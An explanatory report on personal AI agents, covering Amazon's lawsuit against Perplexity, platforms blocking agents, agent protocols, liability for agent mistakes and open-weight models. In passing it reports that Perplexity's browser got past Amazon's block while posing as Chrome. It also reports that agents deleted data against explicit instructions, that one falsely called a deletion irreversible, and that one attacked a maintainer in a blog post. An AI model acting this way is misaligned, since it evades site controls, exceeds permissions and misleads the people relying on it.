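Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, would protect workers' bargaining power by keeping jobs plentiful instead of relying on cash payments. According to Irwin and Brown, he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. People with several job offers can ask for better pay and conditions, whether or not they own an agent. This could work as long as people do such jobs better than machines, or patients and parents prefer a human nurse or teacher.

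## Can websites and device makers shut a user's agent out?

Websites can often shut an agent out, as Amazon has done to Muse since September 2026. A month earlier, a US appeals court refused to treat the provider of a shopping agent as a hacker when the agent worked through the shopper's own browser. But a shop can still forbid agents in its terms or block them with software. Phone makers are in a stronger position, because an agent on a phone can read messages or operate other apps only if the operating system allows it.

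If a user's bank, airline and shops refuse to let an agent log in, it can only give advice, even if the user owns it and runs it entirely at home.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI search company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which has an optional agent, the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to find a coffee grinder on Amazon, the browser on her computer requests Amazon's page and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, where a model works out the next step, such as opening a product page. The servers send that instruction back to the browser, which makes the request to Amazon. Amazon's servers exchange data only with the user's computer.

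Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents were not welcome. According to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. The complaint, which the newsletter Educated Guesswork quotes, also alleges that Comet identified itself to Amazon as Google's Chrome browser.

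On 9 March 2026 a district judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the agent's access, whether or not its customers had. On that view, a shopper could not let an agent use her account without the shop's consent. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it on 16 March, a day before it was due to start (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

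The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges reasoned that "whoever" means a person and that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool. Perplexity is a legal person, but its servers had never contacted Amazon's, so the court concluded that the user had accessed the site. According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), the judges found the clearest account of these connections in an outside brief, EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had joined.

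The judges also worried that, under Amazon's reading of the law, people could be committing a crime just by using an AI browser. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents" (petition summarised by MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September.

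Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint based on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence about its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on which computers contacted which, so this new evidence could matter a great deal.

### What a shop can still do

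The court kept its decision narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. Contract claims can succeed after a hacking claim has failed. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the case of hiQ, a company that collected public profiles from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the hacking law in 2022, but a lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

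If the user is the one accessing the site, she may also be the one breaking its rules. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this problem in his comments on McCarthy (2026), published in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. He sees no easy answer. Making every website's terms enforceable against agents would expose ordinary people to legal risk whenever they failed to check those terms, but site owners need some power to keep out hostile software. Amazon is unlikely to sue shoppers for buying something through an agent, but it could close their accounts. A customer with a Prime membership and many Kindle books would have a lot to lose.

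The ruling also leaves open what happens when an agent runs on its provider's servers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies that offer agents to avoid connecting their own systems directly to the websites their agents visit. Muse, however, opens its own browser on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so a computer that Meta owns contacts the shop. A court might still decide that the user is the one acting, since the virtual machine is used only for her, but Meta could not rely on the argument that won Perplexity its appeal. An OpenClaw agent on a home computer is closer to Comet, even if its user pays a developer for access to the model.

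Whatever the courts decide, a shop can try to block agents with software. It can check how a browser identifies itself, where the connection comes from, and whether the clicks look human. Agents in a large company's data centre are probably easier to spot, because many of them connect from internet addresses that the company is known to own, while an agent on the user's own machine shares the user's address. So both the law and the technology currently make agents on users' own machines somewhat harder to shut out, although a shop can still demand a code from the user's phone at every login.

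### Why Amazon blocked Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on the evening of 20 September 2026, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating conditions they had agreed to as Amazon customers. Bishop (2026) first reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

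Amazon objects that Meta never announced that Muse would visit Amazon's store, that the agent does not identify itself, and that it appears to capture and save customers' passwords. Meta said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords. Both companies may be right, because Meta keeps the passwords in its cloud but outside the compartment where the agent runs. This protects the user if her agent goes wrong, but it would not reassure Amazon if someone broke into the place where Meta keeps the passwords.

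Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison has some merit, and California has required delivery apps to get restaurants' agreement since 2021. But people have always been free to send a friend or an assistant to a shop without asking the shopkeeper. An agent that buys what its user asked for, at the listed price, is more like that assistant than a delivery app. If its provider charges sellers a fee, as Meta plans to, the agent becomes more like a delivery app.

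Amazon also has a less public reason to block agents, which is to protect its advertising income. This amounts to tens of billions of dollars a year, much of it from sellers who pay to appear in search results. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that the possible loss of this income was central to the Perplexity dispute. Perplexity also said that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads", according to Insurance Journal (2025). Agents also make the existing advertisements harder to sell. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* notes that Amazon has to identify automated visits before it bills advertisers. This is more difficult when an agent poses as Chrome.

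The commercial motive does not make the other complaints false. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) said that Perplexity's terms claimed broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon also pointed out that Comet did not offer to add a purchase to a delivery already on its way, which can make the purchase arrive sooner.

Amazon has not always asked permission itself, though the standard it applies to Muse would have required it. Its Buy For Me tool lets people order from other companies' websites inside Amazon's app. Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon, noticed around Christmas 2025 that Amazon had copied her listings and was placing orders for its customers from anonymous addresses. She welcomed the sales until people began to complain, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI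 Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026).

### Shopify's different choice

Shopify, whose software runs millions of online shops, agreed to work with Muse from the day it launched. Muse can search Shopify's product catalogue and pay with Shop Pay, Shopify's own checkout, according to RetailBoss' *Shopify Connects Its Product Catalog With Meta’s Muse AI Agent*. Products are included by default. Merchants can withdraw them or require customers to finish the purchase on the merchant's own site (Purva, 2026, *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts*).

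Companies might make different choices about blocking agents partly because some earn more when customers shop for themselves. Suppose a shop makes $6 on an order, plus $4 from the advertisements a customer sees while browsing. An order from an agent brings in only the $6. If the shop blocks agents, it earns $10 from each customer who comes back to shop without one and nothing from the rest, so blocking is profitable if more than 60% come back. Amazon, with its huge range and paying Prime members, might expect that many. A small shop with no advertising makes $6 on either kind of order, so it loses money if even one customer goes elsewhere. Shopify earns its money from merchants' subscriptions and payments, so it gains when they sell more, wherever the customer starts shopping.

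The share who come back may fall over time, because people who get used to asking Muse for everything might accept whichever shop it can reach. eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* argues that blocking is the right decision for now, because few people use shopping agents, but predicts that Amazon will eventually have to let them in or lose ground to rivals such as Walmart. Amazon may also fear that if it lets agents in, a provider that came to supply a third of its orders could ask for a higher fee or send those orders elsewhere.

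Shopify is open to agents, but it sets conditions too. In 2025 it began instructing automated visitors to its merchants' sites, by default, not to complete purchases without a human. Digiday interpreted this as a boundary between "controlled integration and unregulated automation". Muse has an agreement with Shopify that a home-made agent lacks.

Banks and payment companies can also refuse an agent. Stripe lets Muse pay with a saved method at the more than one million businesses that accept Link, and the single-use cards work at shops that have no arrangement with Meta. But the bank or payment company behind a card can still decline a charge, and a self-hosted agent needs one of these companies to accept it too.

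### What Siri can read

On a phone, the maker of the operating system decides what every other company's software can do. When Apple previewed a new Siri in June 2024, it showed a user asking when her mother's flight would land, and Siri finding the flight in an email and looking up its progress. Apple promised that Siri would also draw on messages, photos and calendars, understand what was on the screen and take actions inside other companies' apps.

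A rival agent installed as an app has had access to much less. iOS, the iPhone's operating system, isolates apps from each other. An app can ask for the user's contacts, calendar or photos, but Apple has traditionally given it no way to read the Messages app or press buttons in another app. Muse can get around some of these limits by connecting to Gmail over the internet, but it can't do the same with Apple's Messages, which has no website. If the mother had sent her flight number by text, Siri could find it, but another company's agent would have to ask for it.

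Even a company that controls the phone may not control the apps on it. In December 2025 ByteDance, which created TikTok, and the manufacturer ZTE released a phone whose Doubao assistant could see the screen and tap through other apps for its user. Within days, people who used the assistant with WeChat, China's dominant messaging and payment app, were logged out, and ByteDance switched off some of its functions.

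### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on the largest platforms, including iOS and Google's Android. Article 6(7) requires them to give other companies free and effective access to the same operating system features that their own services use. Any measures they take to protect the system's integrity must be strictly necessary and proportionate. The Act also covers virtual assistants, but the European Commission named none when it chose the first platforms in 2023. For now, rivals seeking equal treatment must therefore rely mostly on the rules for operating systems.

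In March 2025 the Commission specified nine features that Apple had to open, mainly for connected devices, such as letting other companies' watches show iPhone notifications. In January 2026 it addressed agents directly, opening proceedings to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. If a user can summon Gemini by voice and have it act in her apps, the same article should let her use a competing service in the same way.

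Apple's main objection is privacy, and its main example is Meta. In December 2024 Apple wrote that Meta had made 15 requests for access under the Act, more than any other company. Apple said that granting them all could let Meta read a user's messages and emails, scan her photos and see every call. Meta replied that Apple did not believe in interoperability. Apple's concern is reasonable, because a stray instruction in a message can easily mislead an agent, but it would justify careful permissions better than a ban. The user already trusts one agent with her messages, and under the Act she could decide whether to trust another. Apple has also withheld or delayed some features in Europe, such as controlling an iPhone from a Mac, so these rights have had a downside for European users.

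Meta has also shut rivals out of its own platform. In October 2025 it changed WhatsApp's business terms to exclude general-purpose AI chatbots from January 2026, and ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot left the service. Meta's own assistant stayed, and Muse later joined it. The European Commission opened an investigation under ordinary competition law, and in March 2026 Meta offered to readmit rivals in Europe for a fee.

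The Act offers less help against Amazon. It covers Amazon's marketplace, but Article 6(7) doesn't apply to shops. Another provision lets users authorise a third party to receive the data they generate there, continuously and free of charge. An agent could use that provision to read its user's order history, but the provision creates no right to place an order.

### How the open protocols work

Several companies have published protocols, or shared rules for exchanging messages, that let agents use services such as hotel booking without imitating a human at a browser.

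The agent needs to check when she is free. Her calendar company can give it access through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024. The harness asks the calendar's server for a list of tools and gets back each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it requires. One tool might find free dates between a given start and end date. The harness then makes these tools available to the model along with the harness's own. Any harness that follows the protocol can use any server that does, so nobody has to write a separate connection for each pairing of harness and server.

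Her agent can deal with the hotel's own agent through Agent2Agent, a protocol Google announced in April 2025. The hotel publishes an "agent card", a file at a standard web address that lists what its agent can do and how to log in. Her agent sends it a task, such as finding a quiet room for under $200. The hotel's agent reports whether it is working on the task, needs more information or has finished, and then sends the offer. Neither side has to reveal its model or memory.

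Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, records what a user has agreed to in digitally signed "mandates". If the user is present when her agent books a hotel room, she signs the exact room and price. If not, she can sign limits in advance, such as one room for up to $200 before Friday. The hotel and the card company can check the signature, which becomes invalid if anyone changes the terms after signing. The mandate is also evidence in later disputes, though it does not by itself establish who is behind an agent.

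The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, has looked after Agent2Agent since June 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave it the Model Context Protocol. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the fund's backers. Its board decides on budgets and new projects, while each project's maintainers decide its technical direction. Control of payment protocols is more divided. OpenAI and Stripe published a rival Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, and Google and Shopify followed with a broader protocol for shopping in January 2026.

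These protocols help small developers, who can use them without paying or asking anyone. A hobbyist's agent can call the same calendar tool as Muse. The largest companies still have advantages, because they can pay engineers to work on the specifications and can build the next version into products with millions of users. A protocol can even make exclusion easier, because a site can easily block an agent that identifies itself. This is presumably why Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's visits. Email is similar in that anyone can run a mail server, but Gmail often sends messages from unknown servers to the spam folder.

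### Walled gardens or an open web of agents

In *The Agentic Economy* (2025), David Rothschild, Markus Mobius and colleagues at Microsoft Research explain why common protocols are not enough to guarantee agents access to businesses. They separate "unscripted" interactions, in which agents can discuss things nobody programmed in advance, from "unrestricted" ones, in which any customer's agent may approach any business. Better models and protocols make unscripted interactions possible, but unrestricted ones also depend on market power and rules. In "agentic walled gardens", a platform decides which agents may deal with one another. In an open web of agents, they can find and contact each other freely, as websites and browsers do.

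So far the market is moving towards selective access. Shopify admits Muse on agreed terms, Amazon blocks it, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. OpenAI can at least negotiate. Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in it in February 2026, and within two weeks OpenAI had removed the checkout that competed for Amazon's customers. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* interprets these events as the start of a dominant partnership. Small providers and people who host their own agents have nothing comparable to offer. If access depends on deals between large companies, users will have a reason to choose a large company's agent even when a smaller provider's agent would serve them better.

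Lawmakers could require access instead, as the EU has done for banks. Under payment rules that took effect in 2018, a bank must let a licensed company see a customer's account or start a payment from it if the customer agrees, and the bank may not require the company to sign a contract first. A similar rule for shops would let Muse use Amazon without Amazon's permission. But the banking rules also require the company to get its licence from a regulator and identify itself when it connects. Meta could easily meet those conditions, but Kurian, who is building Pantry Brain to keep track of his own groceries, probably could not unless the rule exempted people who run an agent only for themselves.

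## Who answers when a user's agent does harm?

When a personal agent makes a costly mistake, its user usually bears the loss. American law generally treats what software does through a person's accounts as that person's own act, and providers' terms limit what the user can recover from the provider. Other people the agent harms never agreed to those terms, but they may struggle to prove that the provider or developer was at fault.

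Suppose a café owner has a one-year, fixed-price contract for coffee beans. Her supplier emails, "We're cancelling Tuesday's delivery for the holiday. Please confirm." Her agent misreads this as the end of the contract. It logs in to the supplier's website, cancels all the remaining deliveries, and deletes her invoices and order history because they look out of date. Buying beans elsewhere costs her an extra $4,000, and rebuilding the records costs $1,000. The supplier has already roasted $1,000 worth of beans that it can't sell to anyone else. The total loss is $6,000.

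### Mishaps so far

Agents have already made similar mistakes. Summer Yue had told her OpenClaw agent to check with her first, but it started deleting things without asking. By her account, the agent lost that instruction when the harness compressed a long conversation to fit the model's limits. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin recovered the data.

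Sometimes victims can't tell whose agent harmed them. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular program for drawing charts, rejected code that an OpenClaw agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking his motives. Its owner later came forward, but anonymously.

These accounts come mainly from the people affected. They show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

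### Contracts made by software

The café owner probably could not defend herself by saying that she never cancelled anything. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every American state except New York has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The Act calls such a program an "electronic agent" but treats it as its user's tool, much as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's assistant. The same reasoning would apply to cancelling a contract.

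The Act does let people undo some mistakes. If the owner had pressed the wrong button herself and the site had given her no chance to correct it, she could have escaped the result by reporting the error promptly. But the rule covers an error "made by the individual", so a court might not extend it to an error made by her agent.

She could also argue that the supplier should have noticed the mistake, since it had written to her about a single delivery that morning. A person at the supplier might well have noticed, but the website accepted the cancellation. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered whose knowledge counts in such a case. After a technical fault, trading programs had exchanged two cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange, Quoine, reversed the trades. The majority asked what the programmer had known when writing the software,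 found no knowledge of any mistake, and held that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. That test suits a program with fixed rules but is much less useful for a language model, because nobody wrote a rule that led the agent to cancel the coffee.

Companies also have to answer for their own software. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it had given a passenger about a refund. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages.

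### Why the law of human agents fits only in part

If an office manager had cancelled the contract without permission, the café owner could have dismissed him and sued him for her losses. The supplier might also have been able to sue him for claiming authority he didn't have. An AI agent owns nothing, and nobody can sue it. Under the *Restatement* of agency law, a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense.

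Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, explains in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) why the usual ways of disciplining human agents work badly on software. Fines and prison deter people because people value money and freedom, which AI agents do not value by default. A developer could perhaps train an agent to value its own money, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. Penalties also often address the wrong problem. The café's agent cancelled the contract because it misread an email, and it had nothing to gain from doing so.

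In *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, Chaffer (2025) proposes that agents lock up digital tokens as a deposit before a risky task and forfeit some of them for misconduct. The proposal is purely theoretical. The user or provider would actually own the tokens, so any deterrent effect would be on the owner rather than the agent. A large enough deposit could still help compensate the supplier.

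Kolt warns that copying the rules on employers could let companies reduce their liability by supervising their AI agents less, because a principal with more control over an agent's work is more likely to be liable for the harm the agent does. He prefers to ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the money to put it right. He also sees a useful model in the *Restatement*'s rule that principals are liable if they were negligent in choosing, training or supervising an agent, because a similar rule could apply to developers and providers.

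That rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits software whose behaviour is so hard to predict. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because any provider can foresee that agents will sometimes misread emails and act on them, even though nobody could have predicted this particular cancellation.

The right standard of care is also hard to choose. If the law held a specialised bookkeeping agent to the standard of a good bookkeeper, but held a general agent to a lower one, large developers might avoid making specialised agents. Kolt fears that companies with less money and weaker safety work would make them instead. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest starting from a simpler rule that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent in place of a person.

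Some scholars would not apply agency law directly. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) treats that law as a list of "harms to avoid and goals to meet" when designing agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that most of this debate relies on the common law of countries such as the United States and neglects other legal systems.

### Who could have prevented the loss

Four parties could have saved the café's contract or its records.

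| Party | What it could have done | What stands in the way of making it pay |
|---|---|---|
| User | Required approval for cancellations; kept a backup | Little, since most of the loss is already hers |
| Provider | Made the harness stop before cancelling or deleting anything | Its terms cap what it owes the user |
| Developer | Trained the model to query ambiguous messages | It is hard to trace one error to a fault in training |
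| Supplier | Made its site ask for confirmation or wait a day | It received what looked like a valid instruction |

One way to choose among them is to compare the cost of each precaution with the loss it would prevent. Suppose one user in 2,000 suffers a $6,000 mishap like this each year, so the expected loss is $3 per user. A backup service that costs $20 a year isn't worth buying for this risk alone. But if the provider can add an approval step for 10 cents per user, it would spend $100,000 on a million users to prevent 500 mishaps that cost $3 million. American courts often decide whether someone was negligent by making a similar comparison, which the judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. On these figures, the provider should pay. If the owner had switched the approval step off, or had run the agent herself, she would have a much weaker claim.

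Providers' terms can shift the loss back to her anyway. OpenAI's consumer terms have capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service over the previous 12 months, and Meta's general terms use the same formula. Someone on a $20-a-month plan could recover at most $240 of the $5,000 she lost. Muse's refunds and return guarantees apply to purchases, so they wouldn't help with a cancelled contract. OpenClaw's licence offers the software "as is" and disclaims all liability.

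The supplier never accepted any of these terms and could sue the provider over the wasted beans. But American courts often reject negligence claims between strangers when the only loss is financial. The supplier would probably find it easier to bill the café.

### Infrastructure for agents

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan, Kevin Wei and colleagues argue that shared systems outside the agents are needed as well as better models, just as road safety depends on traffic lights as well as driving lessons. These systems would tie actions to an agent and its user, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and undo harm.

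Each running agent would carry its own identifier so that its actions could be traced to it, with cryptography preventing others from copying the identifier. Identifying the model wouldn't be enough, because two Muses with the same model can have different users, memories and tools. If the café's agent passed the cancellation to a second agent, the identifier could connect the second agent to the first. It could also link to the owner's legal identity, and to certificates in which a provider or auditor vouches for facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use or whether a person reviews its actions. The supplier's site could then refuse cancellations from agents that nobody supervises.

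A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy practices. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. Some claims also cannot be checked. For example, no auditor can yet guarantee that a language model will never misread an email.

The second group of systems would shape an agent's dealings with others. The supplier could give agents a separate entrance to its site, with a one-day wait for cancellations. During an attack, it could close that entrance while people continued to order. An oversight layer would let someone reject risky steps, as Meta's Sentinel already does. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may hesitate to let users restrict actions that earn the companies money, such as purchases. They also propose common ways for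 agents to communicate and make binding commitments, for example by placing a payment in escrow.

If something still went wrong, the supplier or its agent could file an incident report that included the identifier. One report might look like a user's carelessness, but 40 reports about misread holiday notices would show the provider what to fix. Reports matter even more for self-hosted agents, whose activity no company monitors. Companies might fear for their reputations, so Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, as in aviation. Someone would also have to filter out false reports, which agents can write convincingly.

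An action is easiest to undo, or roll back, when the software is designed to allow it. The harness could keep deleted invoices for 30 days, and the supplier's site could list the contract as "pending cancellation" until the next day. A rollback would no longer be enough once the supplier had sold the café's beans to someone else. Businesses may resist rollbacks because they can't plan well if customers can reverse any order. And users may supervise their agents less if they expect someone else to repair the damage. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, where the user pays a premium and a share of the cost.

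A harness that keeps deleted files helps its user from the first day, while an identifier is useful only if many websites recognise it. That is a good reason to start with rollbacks and approval steps, which would have prevented most of the café's loss. An identifier would have added little because the supplier already knew whose account it was.

### Anonymity and who issues the identifiers

Identifiers matter most when an agent acts outside its user's named accounts. With an identifier, Shambaugh could have learned whom to hold responsible for the blog post. But an identifier could also expose a nurse whose agent sends a journalist evidence of fraud at her hospital. Chan and colleagues accept that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and people with unusual ideas, and could put some people in danger. If records of what each agent had done leaked, criminals would also learn which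 agents were worth attacking.

An agent's identifier could keep its user's name private. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and reveal it only under set conditions, as internet providers do with their customers' details in criminal investigations. Alternatively, the identifier could prove only that some real person is responsible for the agent. That would reassure a website's operator, but Shambaugh would still not know whom to sue.

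Chan and colleagues leave open who should hold the identities, but suggest building on existing logins, such as Google accounts, or on national digital wallets. Meta could easily issue identifiers to its own Muses, but someone who hosts her own agent would need another issuer. A government could issue them to everyone, though some people would not want it to know which agent is theirs. Websites offer a third model. They prove their identity with certificates from many competing organisations, including Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues them free. But a few browser makers decide which of these organisations to trust. Whoever can withdraw an identifier can shut an agent out of every site that requires one, so the choice of issuer affects who controls agents as well as who answers for them.

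### The law in late 2026

The Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts say existing American law may not cover agents that go rogue. If so, the threat of lawsuits would give developers only a weak incentive to keep their agents safe. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the policy to lead to disputes over who pays.

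Several members of Congress want legislation to decide who is liable. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Their bill would not help the café, whose agent used a valid password. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is broader and would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

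The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this part of the draft ambitious. The supplier is clearly a third party and might recover the cost of its beans from the developer. The café owner lost five times as much, but the clause might not protect her because she is the agent's user. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

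The sponsors call their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave states free to go further (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Since January 2026, California has barred companies and people who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. They can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault.

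The EU's AI Act lets regulators fine developers but gives injured people no right to compensation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove that a company's fault had caused harm, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, amid renewed calls for such a law.

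The EU's revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect even if nobody was careless, and no terms of service can exclude this. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Dots arrived in Europe a week too early to be covered, although a substantial update could bring it under the new rules. The directive exempts free open-source software developed outside any business, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses or the loss of data used for work. A family whose agent deleted its photographs might therefore have a claim, but the café owner would get nothing for her invoices or her contract.

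## How could control be spread beyond a few developers?

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that a few large companies will control most people's agents unless researchers and governments build an alternative. It favours agent advocates, which are controlled by their users and serve only them. Published models, portable memory, public computers, competition law and cooperatives could all help, and people have tried some version of each. None would take every part of an agent out of the large companies' control. The trained model is the hardest part to move, because very few organisations can afford to make a good one.

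### The case for agent advocates

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish representatives from go-betweens. A lawyer represents one client, while a matchmaker deals with two people and may have interests of his own. Kapoor and colleagues class Amazon, Google and Meta as go-betweens and expect the first successful agents to be go-betweens too. These companies already have users, data on how those users work, and billions of dollars invested in models. They can also buy smaller rivals or undercut them. Users may guide such agents, but "ultimate control will remain firmly with centralized developers".

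The paper calls for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, open standards for agent safety and for how agents work together, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

Kapoor and colleagues admit that similar hopes have failed before. In the 1970s, hobbyists in Silicon Valley's Homebrew Computer Club built small machines as an alternative to IBM's mainframes. Volunteers later ran electronic bulletin boards from home, and the early internet had no single owner. Each time, large companies regained control. Raskar's comparison of today's AI to the age of mainframes therefore gives limited reason for optimism, because the personal computers that followed came to run mostly Microsoft's software.

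Kapoor and colleagues think agents may help decentralised tools succeed where earlier ones failed, because those tools required technical skill that an agent can supply. In *A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures* (2012), Arvind Narayanan and colleagues studied the earlier failures and found that few people adopted tools for storing and managing their own data. An agent could do much of the work that put people off. But large services also won because they were cheaper and more people used them, and agents don't remove those advantages. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that a company that starts out making agent advocates may find platform agents more profitable.

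### Open-weight models and self-hosting

Open-weight models are the only remedy that gives users the trained model itself, and existing copies keep working even if the developer shuts down.

The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they haven't released.

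Other measures give a longer lag. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. An earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests may better reflect how models perform in everyday use.

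Even a ten-month lag would matter little for most errands, since last winter's best models could already compare prices and fill in forms. It would matter more in a negotiation against a stronger agent. Reliability is a separate concern, because open-weight models cheated more often than the best closed ones in Gray Swan's tests.

Few people could run K3.1 Pro at home. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it has 3 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, the model needs 1.5 terabytes of fast memory, about 50 to 100 times what an ordinary laptop has. *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (字母榜, 2026) reports that the model uses only about 104 billion parameters for any one token, but it uses different ones for each token, so the computer needs fast access to all of them. A server with eight of Nvidia's larger chips could hold the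 model, but would cost several hundred thousand dollars. Smaller models can run at home, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, published in August 2025, which needs only 16 gigabytes of memory but is much less capable.

Most users of a large open-weight model will therefore rent access to it. They still have more freedom than users of a closed model, because many companies can host the same file. If one host raises its prices or starts reading users' mail, a user can move to another and keep the same model.

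The developer still decides what to publish next, and its training choices remain in every copy until someone retrains that copy. Moonshot, for example, deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, Perplexity retrained a copy to answer questions that the original had censored.

For now, users of the best open-weight models depend on a few Chinese developers. American export rules restrict the advanced chips those developers need, so officials in Washington can delay their next model. The Chinese government can also influence which topics their models cover. Relying on American developers is risky too. Kapoor and colleagues point out that Meta and Google have little reason to license models for agents that take revenue from their platforms. Amazon published Ergo but blocks Muse from its shop, so it may not welcome shopping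 agents built on Ergo either.

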